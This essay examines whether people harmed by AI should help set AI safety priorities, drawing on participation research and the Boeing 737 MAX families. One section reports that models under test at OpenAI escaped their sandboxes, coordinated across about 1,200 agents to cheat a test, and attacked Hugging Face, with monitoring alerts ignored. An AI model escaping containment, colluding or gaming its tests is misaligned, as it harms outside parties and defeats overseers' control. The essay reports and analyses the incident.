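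This question goes back at least to Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 ranked forms of citizen participation on an eight-rung ladder from "manipulation" to "citizen control". Bondre, writing for an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, quotes her view that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". Such participation lets those in charge claim that they considered every side while only some sides benefit.

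It is often hard to prove that an organiser consulted harmed people mainly to gain legitimacy, because an honest organiser may also reject their advice. Amsterdam refused to stop Smart Check but removed age from the model after its council objected, so it kept control of the decision while still listening.

### What AI companies do in practice

Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked in commercial AI laboratories and three outside specialists for *Going public* (2023), between September 2022 and January 2023. Most interviewees were already interested in public participation, but they tended to list methods they had heard of rather than ones they had used. Groves and colleagues concluded that companies probably did little to involve the public. Where companies did so, participants had no power over decisions and their involvement had little lasting effect.

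The interviewees mostly believed in participation but could not get their employers to invest in it. It took time and money, nobody was responsible for it, and companies did not reward the staff who tried. One interviewee wanted to do more but ranked it below other work, such as making language models truthful. Companies that sought outside input often consulted subject specialists instead of ordinary people.

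One employee of a large company recalled an instruction to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The employee also described colleagues who spoke to a few black people, heard no objection, and took this as proof that the company was being fair.

General-purpose models were also harder to discuss with the public. One interviewee had brought members of the public together to talk about the benefits and harms of AI models in general, but the conversation lacked focus and the company saw no use in it. People respond better to a specific product with a specific use. This favours involving harmed people, who can start from an actual welfare decision or arrest and ask whether a frontier model would make the same mistake.

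These interviews took place before OpenAI and Anthropic began their 2023 public-input exercises, and 12 people are too few to show what is typical. Kallina and colleagues provide broader evidence, though about AI developers generally rather than frontier laboratories. They surveyed 130 practitioners, who each described one system, and interviewed ten of them at length.

Of the 29 organisations whose guidance they read, including the OECD and Amnesty International, 26 wanted involvement to shift some decision-making power towards the people affected. Only 11 per cent of the practitioners gave that as a reason for involving anyone. The most common reason, at 58 per cent, was to understand people's needs, and the interviews suggest that this mostly meant customers' needs. The gap was just as clear in whom they involved:

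| Group | Practitioners whose system affected it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

The researchers found no evidence that practitioners were more likely to involve a group if they expected their system to affect it. But 4 per cent of 130 is only about five people, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

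Timing also limited participants' influence. The most common methods were prototype testing (42 per cent) and usability testing (41 per cent), which usually happen after a company has decided what to build. None of the ten interviewees had worked with users or affected people to decide a system's purpose. Eight said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and one reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", much like the employee whom Groves and colleagues quote.

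The survey gives little support to the idea that companies involve people mainly to look legitimate. Only 14 per cent of practitioners chose increasing public trust as a reason. Some may have been reluctant to admit to this motive, and executives may have motives that their staff do not share. But Groves and colleagues found that companies had little incentive even to publish what they did, which would be odd if publicity were the main purpose. The problem at most of these companies seems to be that they don't ask people outside the market for their products.

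The practitioners probably favoured involvement more than average, since the invitation mentioned the subject. Most were men in Britain, and 99 of the 130 came from a website that pays people to answer surveys.

### What participation costs the participants

Taking part takes time, and organisers do not always pay harmed people for it. A claimant who attended a two-hour meeting every month and read for three hours before each one would spend 60 hours a year, worth €2,100 at the rate the Data Workers' Inquiry paid. Being paid may also reduce a claimant's means-tested benefits, because it raises their income.

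Payment alone doesn't make an arrangement fair either. Sloane and colleagues describe contractors who collected photographs of minority people's faces for Google, giving them small rewards and having them sign consent forms. They note that people in such projects are often too poor to refuse the money easily and may agree based on partial or misleading information.

Dalal, Hall and Johnson (2024), in *Provocation*, use an imagined example to trace who benefits from participation. Thuy, who works to preserve Vietnamese culture, labels photographs so that a company's image generator will depict Vietnam more accurately. The company pays her once and gives her no share in the result. It then charges Vietnamese users for the improved model, while textbook publishers who might have hired Vietnamese advisers generate their pictures instead. The example draws on the researchers' experience of such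 projects, but it shows only how participants might lose out, not how often they do.

Participants may also have to look at the kind of material that hurt them. Dalal and colleagues point out that many projects expose people to demeaning or psychologically harmful AI output. A single session of provoking a chatbot into prejudice distressed some of the Korean red-teamers. Members of a standing panel might face similar material several times a year, or have to describe their own arrest or investigation to each new group of officials.

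These burdens make people harder to recruit, especially when they have little reason to trust the organiser. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined how 37 AI projects found participants and interviewed five researchers about their own recruitment. Most projects went through existing organisations, and all five researchers relied heavily on personal contacts. One researcher's colleague had emailed dozens of local charities without arranging a single partnership. Another researcher regretted leaving out a group of people, which they had done because the necessary approvals could have added years to the study.

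Charities and community groups can help with introductions, but this takes staff time, often without funding. When few people are willing to take part, organisers are also more likely to return to the same ones, who may end up speaking for thousands they have never met. The work may also fail even if everyone is sincere. Three of the five researchers said their partners were no longer using the AI tools they had built together.

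If participants have no influence, they bear these burdens while the organiser gets the credit. Such a panel therefore does more damage than an unnecessary meeting, particularly when its members have already suffered a loss.

### Can organisers fix a weak process?

Sloane and colleagues want to improve participation, not reduce it. They recommend asking people for consent, paying those who agree, designing each consultation for a specific setting, and making long-term commitments where the aim is justice. They also propose a shared database of failed participation projects so organisers can learn from them.

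Companies are unlikely to adopt all this unprompted. Kallina and colleagues therefore suggest that the law require an impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the developer reports how it agreed on the system's purpose with the people affected. European law does not require this. Bondre notes that the EU's AI Act contains few requirements for participation, and that its provisions on risk management and assessing the impact on people's rights do not explicitly include any.

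An organiser can satisfy a legal duty to involve people just by holding a meeting, as the planning workshops show. Most of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed favoured some regulation, but one expected companies to look for ways around it. A duty to publish the advice and respond to it would be harder to satisfy with a meeting alone.

Defenders of participation can also say there is nothing wrong with seeking acceptance. A safety institute needs data workers to report faults and claimants to answer its surveys, and they have little reason to do so if they think it ignores people like them. Acceptance becomes a problem when it rests on a false belief. If the public wrongly thinks harmed people helped choose the tests, journalists and politicians may stop asking who did. One can call acceptance earned if people would still give it after learning how the institution reached its decision.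 The experiment in Flanders suggests that many people would not accept a decision if the institution had asked for advice and followed none of it.

### How to tell a working process from a decorative one

In *From inclusion to illusion*, Corsi, Melis and colleagues (2025) suggest examining who has power in any participatory AI project, what its goals are, who takes part and in what setting. These are sensible questions, but two observers could apply them to the same panel and disagree. Three narrower questions are easier to answer from dates and documents.

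**Could the participants have advised the institution to stop?** They could if they met before it signed the main contracts and their terms of reference allowed that advice. Bondre observes that funding and timetables usually assume a project will produce a piece of technology, which leaves participants little room to conclude that it shouldn't be built. She cites a Danish job placement project in which data scientists set out to profile unemployed people, while caseworkers thought the real problem was contradictions within the organisation. For a frontier developer, stopping might mean delaying a release or dropping a planned use of a model. A panel without this option can still do honest work on smaller matters if the organiser tells its members at the outset what has already been decided.

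An institute can show whether consulting a panel of harmed people changed its priorities by publishing its ranking before and after. Suppose it can fund ten of 20 listed tests and replaces two of its chosen ten after the panel meets. If the minutes show that the panel argued for the two new tests and staff had not planned them, the panel probably made a difference. An unchanged list in one year proves little, because the panel may have agreed with the staff, but five unchanged lists would be suspicious. Staff could also fake a change by leaving two obvious tests off the first list for the panel to "discover". Developers' public-input exercises have mostly not reached this stage, since they asked how a chatbot should behave rather than which risks the company should test for.

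**Did the institution explain its refusals?** A useful explanation is specific enough for someone to challenge. If the institution says that an existing test already covers a failure, panel members can ask to see the test and check whether it includes cases like theirs. A reply such as "We value this contribution and will keep it in mind" gives no reason for the refusal, so they have nothing to check.

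## Do lessons from past harms carry over to catastrophic AI risks?

A panel of people harmed by AI could have real influence over which tests an institute runs and still know nothing useful about bioweapons. Nobody has yet lived through a pandemic engineered with AI's help or a catastrophe caused by losing control of an advanced AI system. A welfare claimant flagged for fraud by an algorithm has no special knowledge of either danger. Giving her a say in how to prepare for them might only divert staff and money from work on the worst outcomes.

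That could be a heavy loss. Suppose a test for pathogen design lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill ten million people by one in 100,000, saving 100 lives on average. Another test might spare 1,000 people a wrongful fraud investigation, which is valuable, but most people would rank it lower. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that wanted less talk of AI doomsday, defends the principle behind this arithmetic, which is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

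Lessons about technical failures probably don't carry over well. Robodebt's claimants understood payslips, for example, but that knowledge doesn't help with risks from viruses. People in the earlier cases also learned how institutions behave when a system goes wrong, though. Officials ignored warnings, staff trusted the computer, people flagged by the system were treated with suspicion, and appeals failed. Some of this knowledge might carry over, because AI companies also have managers, deadlines and complaints procedures.

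### Warnings, appeals, blame and deference

Of the lessons from past harms, the one about ignored warnings has the closest counterpart in frontier AI. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test. Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 AI agents in separate sandboxes had used a shared message board to cheat, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

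OpenAI had several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the evaluation continued. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on. Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried about poor monitoring during tests, according to a New York Times report whose opening appears in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time.

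The Dutch parents who wrote to a minister in 2013 would recognise this, but they probably could not have helped, because people inside OpenAI had already given the warnings. Hindsight also makes the lesson look easier to apply than it is. If a developer's staff raise 200 concerns a year and two of them point to a real danger, investigators will find those two after an accident. Before the accident, managers would have had to stop work 200 times or know which two mattered, and people whose own warnings were once ignored are no better at picking them out. More modestly, the parents could reasonably ask that whoever receives a warning must answer it in writing, and that the person who gave it can take it to someone with no stake in the release date.

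Appeals are a weaker parallel. A claimant can appeal because an official has made a decision about her, but the victims of a pandemic have no such decision to appeal. The nearest equivalent is an outside report that never reaches the people who could act on it, as happened when Allan Brooks told OpenAI's support staff about his delusion. The same staff might be the first to hear that an AI agent has broken into a customer's computers.

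People flagged by a fraud system had to prove their innocence, whereas much of the early coverage of the Hugging Face breach blamed the software. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) objected that phrases such as "out-of-control AI" drew attention away from the people who had designed and configured the tests. Their objection had merit, since OpenAI itself reported that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

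Safeguards against catastrophe could also lead to false accusations, as some past systems did. A filter might look for people planning an attack among ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If one user in a million is planning one, that is 900 people. A filter that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 810 dangerous people and about 900,000 innocent ones, or roughly 1,100 false positives for each correct flag. People wrongly accused of benefit fraud have no special knowledge of bombs, but their experience is relevant to this safeguard because they know what a false accusation does to a person and what someone needs to clear their name.

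The lesson about deferring to machines carries over badly. Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams because of a face match they should have doubted, but at OpenAI the monitoring tool was right and the test went on anyway. A rule drawn from Williams's arrest, such as never acting on a computer's alert alone, could do harm in a laboratory. Stopping a test for an hour because of a false alarm does far less harm than locking up an innocent man for 30 hours.

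Even where a pattern does carry over, others besides the people harmed know about it. Accident researchers have studied ignored warnings in nuclear power, oil drilling and aviation for decades. Domino and Weedon note that the independent investigation of the breach treated governance as outside its scope, so somebody else needed to ask about it. An accident researcher could have done that as well as a benefit claimant, and perhaps better.

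The breach also makes the original objection slightly out of date, because Hugging Face staff have now dealt with AI agents that escaped their developer's control, although on a small scale. A developer that wants advice from harmed people on containing agents should start with those staff.

### What the Boeing relatives added

Aviation is a better test, because its catastrophes are rare but have happened, and bereaved relatives have tried to change the rules afterwards. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty reading could make it force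 the nose down when nothing was wrong.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, had delegated much of the work to Boeing, which appointed and supervised the engineers who approved parts of the design on the government's behalf. In June 2020, the first draft of a Senate bill ordered only a two-year study of the problem. AviationPros' *Senate Proposal Would Strengthen FAA Oversight of Boeing Plane Designs* (2020) reports that relatives of the dead sent many emails to 59 committee staff. Within about a week, a new draft required the FAA to appoint these engineers itself and barred managers from stopping them talking to the regulator.

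Nadia Milleron, whose daughter Samya Stumo died in the second crash, said the committee's staff had realised they "would look terrible". Besides the relatives, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, also applied pressure by refusing to support a weak bill. She had changed her position since 2018, when she wrote an amendment that removed some of the last limits on delegation.

Samya's father, Michael Stumo, testified on 17 June. The table compares the requests in his testimony with the provisions of the December 2020 law. His requests come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *Examining the Federal Aviation Administration's Oversight of Aircraft Certification* (2023), and the list of provisions comes from the committee's *Cantwell, Congressional Aviation Leaders Applaud Comprehensive Bipartisan, Bicameral Aircraft Safety*.

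| What Stumo asked for | What the committee's summary of the law lists |
|---|---|
| FAA power to appoint, supervise and remove the engineers who act for it | FAA approval and removal of these engineers, with safety advisers in direct contact with them |
| No delegation of safety-critical systems | Delegation only after the FAA has checked the assumptions behind critical features |
| A lifetime limit on approved designs | No limit, but a safety analysis of the whole aircraft when a company changes an old design |
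| Criminal penalties | Fines of up to $1 million, but no prison terms |
| Public access to documents about crashes | A duty on manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, but no public access |

Specialists had already supplied most of the content. Stumo relied heavily on an October 2019 review by aviation authorities from several countries, which had found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's engineers and too few qualified FAA staff to oversee them. He also got information from whistleblowers. People inside the FAA also knew of the technical fault. Jacobsen (2024) wrote in *Jacobsen Testimony* that he saw at once that the plane had a serious design flaw when an FAA colleague sent him flight data from the first crash.

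The relatives' clearest contribution was to stop Congress from treating these findings as a subject for further study. Stumo complained that the FAA had not responded to the international review eight months after it came out, and he asked Congress to make the agency carry out the review's recommendations. Politicians later thanked the families. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) described the law as the result of nearly two years of investigation, public hearings and "countless conversations" with the families and the aviation community. Such thanks are weak evidence of the families' influence, because few politicians would tell grieving relatives that they had made no difference. The change between the two drafts is better evidence, though it doesn't show how much was due to the relatives and how much to Cantwell.

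### An engineer who had lost his sister

Javier de Luis had both kinds of knowledge. He was an aerospace engineer with a doctorate from MIT, and his sister Graziella died in the second crash. In his *Statement of Javier de Luis* (2020), he asked the Senate whether the MAX was stable with MCAS switched off. If it was, he saw little reason to keep the software. If it wasn't, the proposed repair might be dangerous, because it would switch MCAS off whenever two sensors disagreed. The question was sharp, but the international review had asked for the same data eight months earlier. He also told the senators that the second crash had revealed nothing investigators could not have learned from the first.

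De Luis came closest to an original proposal in *Addendum to the Statement of Javier de Luis* (2020). The FAA struggles to keep good engineers because so few new airliners appear, so he suggested that 20 or 30 independent experts from universities, the armed forces and NASA review each design before production and again before delivery. The law created something similar, with teams drawn from federal agencies, and the FAA must answer their recommendations in writing. His idea may have contributed to this provision, but Cantwell had raised NASA's involvement at Stumo's hearing before Stumo mentioned de Luis.

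The law also required an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. De Luis joined it at Cantwell's urging, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*. The 24 members worked for almost a year, read 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed 250 employees at six sites and studied thousands of survey responses. Their report, published in February 2024, made 27 findings and 53 recommendations, and no member dissented.

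De Luis presented the main finding in the Senate Commerce Committee's *FAA Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Expert Panel Report* (2025). Boeing's managers told employees that safety came first, but employees saw that it did so only as long as they met production targets. Those who spoke up heard little back and risked losing a raise. Boeing's managers acted much like the executives who hurried OpenAI's tests. However, the panel learned this about Boeing from its workforce rather than from the bereaved. Because all 24 members signed the same report, outsiders cannot tell which findings, if any, depended on de Luis. His qualifications might have earned him a place even if his sister had not died in the crash. Najmedin Meshkati, another member, had studied failures in dangerous industries for four decades and had visited Chernobyl and Fukushima.

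The panel does show that a harmed person can work with confidential material. Its members signed non-disclosure agreements and published a critical report without revealing protected data. This gives some support to having harmed people advise on frontier tests, though a company's production records are much less dangerous than instructions for making a pathogen.

De Luis's loss also seems to have made him unusually persistent. After the report came out, he told Fox Business that he had "zero" confidence in change in the near term (*Brother of 737 Max crash victim bashes DOJ's 'sweetheart' plea deal*). Yet almost six years after the crash, he and other relatives were still raising concerns about the nominee for deputy transportation secretary in the *Senate Transportion Committee Letter on Bradbury Nomination* (2025).

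Other bereaved families have played a similar part, pressing officials to make changes that investigators had already identified. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the National Transportation Safety Board sent the FAA 33 recommendations. By September 2026 the board was still dissatisfied with the response to a third of them (Funk, 2026, *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision*). Relatives stood beside the board's chair at the Capitol to demand action, and in November they were still pressing Congress for a safety bill (Rose, 2026, *Families push more air safety measures as FAA grapples with system improvements*).

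None of this is a reason to give a benefit claimant a role in preventing pandemics. The Boeing relatives campaigned about the aircraft that had killed their families and the regulator that had approved it. The closest AI equivalent is the parents suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. Aircraft manufacturers and regulators can also learn from one crash in time to prevent the next. De Luis believed that his sister would have lived if the FAA had grounded the MAX after the first crash. The worst AI risks might cause a first disaster too large for anyone to learn from, so developers have to learn from smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face breach.

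### Do the two kinds of risk compete for attention?

People who work on present harms have their own version of the objection, arguing that talk of catastrophe takes attention from people whom AI is hurting now. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes this argument on behalf of poorer countries, saying that wealthy countries' fear of extinction can minimise future suffering while ignoring actual suffering.

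Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the American and British public. Some read five headlines about AI threatening humanity, others read headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated several possible effects of AI.

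Headlines about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. The one worrying result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants generally thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read.

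So the public can apparently worry about both present harms and catastrophes, at least during a survey. But the objection to involving harmed people is about the opposite effect, that attention to present harms would weaken work on catastrophes. The experiments also measured concern, not budgets. People can take on a second worry without giving up the first, but an institute with a fixed budget has to drop some tests to run others. In 2025 the British government announced that its institute would not focus on bias, and it did not need to change anyone's mind about bias to do so.

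Paying a panel of harmed people would cost relatively little, about €25,000 a year for 12 people giving 60 hours each at the Data Workers' Inquiry's rate. Which tests the panel displaces matters much more. Replacing the only test of whether a model can help design pathogens could be a serious mistake, while nothing would be lost by replacing a duplicate test of chatbot politeness.

### Two research communities

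Researchers who might connect past harms with future ones often work separately. AI ethics research mostly studies bias, accountability and present harms, while AI safety research has concentrated on controlling advanced systems. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 relevant papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 609 (9.5 per cent) used terms from both fields.

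They then mapped who had written papers together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. By their count, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one community. If two groups of about this size chose partners at random, the figure would be close to 50 per cent. The links between the fields were also fragile, as 5 per cent of papers provided more than 85 per cent of them.

The split is less complete than this suggests. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of the authors on their map as mixed because their papers used terms from both fields. Some separation is also normal, since specialists in most subjects write mainly with colleagues in their own field. The study left out preprints and online forums, where a good deal of safety research appears.

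Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that keep AI safety and AI ethics researchers apart. Critics of safety research say it postpones justice for people whom AI is already harming. Critics of ethics research say its calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on. Harmed people could help with the second problem by reporting failures specific enough to test, such as "the model left my proof of rent out of the summary."

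Researchers from both sides met at Stanford in November 2023. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes how the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell used safety research to argue for inclusion. He and Simon Zhuang had shown mathematically that a system that optimises only some of the things a person cares about can eventually make her much worse off, because it takes resources from the things its score leaves out. The result also applies when the things left out matter to different people.

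Suppose an AI system divides 12 hours of staff time a day between deciding benefit claims and helping people appeal. If it is scored only on the number of claims decided, it will move all 12 hours to claims. People whose claims are wrongly refused will then have no help appealing, leaving them worse off than before the system was introduced.

Some of the audience doubted that the proof fits real systems, because it assumes that the things people care about are independent. For example, if careful decisions prevent the errors that people appeal against, a system optimized for accuracy will help people who would otherwise have appealed too. The argument also supports counting excluded people's interests, but a survey might do that without giving anyone a seat. The argument is weaker for a pandemic, since almost everyone wants to avoid one. People's interests differ more over the precautions,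 such as a filter that flags 900,000 innocent users.

### One agenda, two agendas, or a test of relevance

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to share research programmes and venues, pointing out that both already study how to understand opaque models and how people can reliably supervise complex systems. On this view, harmed people would help set a single agenda. The Hugging Face breach gives the proposal some support, because ordinary management failures contributed to a problem that safety researchers had long feared. But a single agenda needs one ranking of harms, and any ranking by expected deaths would put most of the harms that claimants know about near the bottom.

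With separate agendas, harmed people would help set priorities for welfare, policing and chatbots, while specialists handled weapons and loss of control. Each group would work on what it knows, and a frightening forecast could not draw money away from work on present harms. But some problems belong on both agendas. For example, developers build a filter for weapons requests to prevent catastrophe, but people it wrongly flags experience it as an accusation.

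A more selective approach would involve harmed people wherever their experience bears on a particular decision, whichever field that decision belongs to:

| Decision | People with relevant experience |
|---|---|
| How to test a model that summarises benefit claims | Claimants whom earlier systems wrongly accused |
| How a chatbot should treat a user in crisis | Bereaved families and people who have recovered from such a crisis |
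| What happens to users whom a weapons filter flags | People whom fraud or policing systems wrongly flagged |
| How to contain AI agents during tests | Staff at Hugging Face, and employees who raised the alarm at OpenAI |
| How much a model could help someone design a pathogen | No harmed people yet, so biologists and model testers |

The Boeing case fits this approach best, because the relatives had experience with the product and the regulator they wanted to change. The approach would also answer much of the original objection, because people who know only about welfare benefits would not be asked to advise on pathogens.

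Somebody still has to judge what counts as relevant, and a developer could define it so narrowly that nobody qualifies. Participants at the Stanford workshop faced this problem when discussing who is qualified to contribute. Limiting the discussion to current users, for instance, would leave out communities that a technology may affect before they have access to it. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, called community advocacy groups "a notable omission" from much safety work but left their precise role open. As one safeguard, people could nominate themselves by naming a decision and the question they would ask about it, and the institute would give reasons if it turned them down.

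A test of relevance cannot settle how much money should go to present harms and how much to catastrophes, because neither a wrongly accused claimant nor a virologist has special insight into that question.
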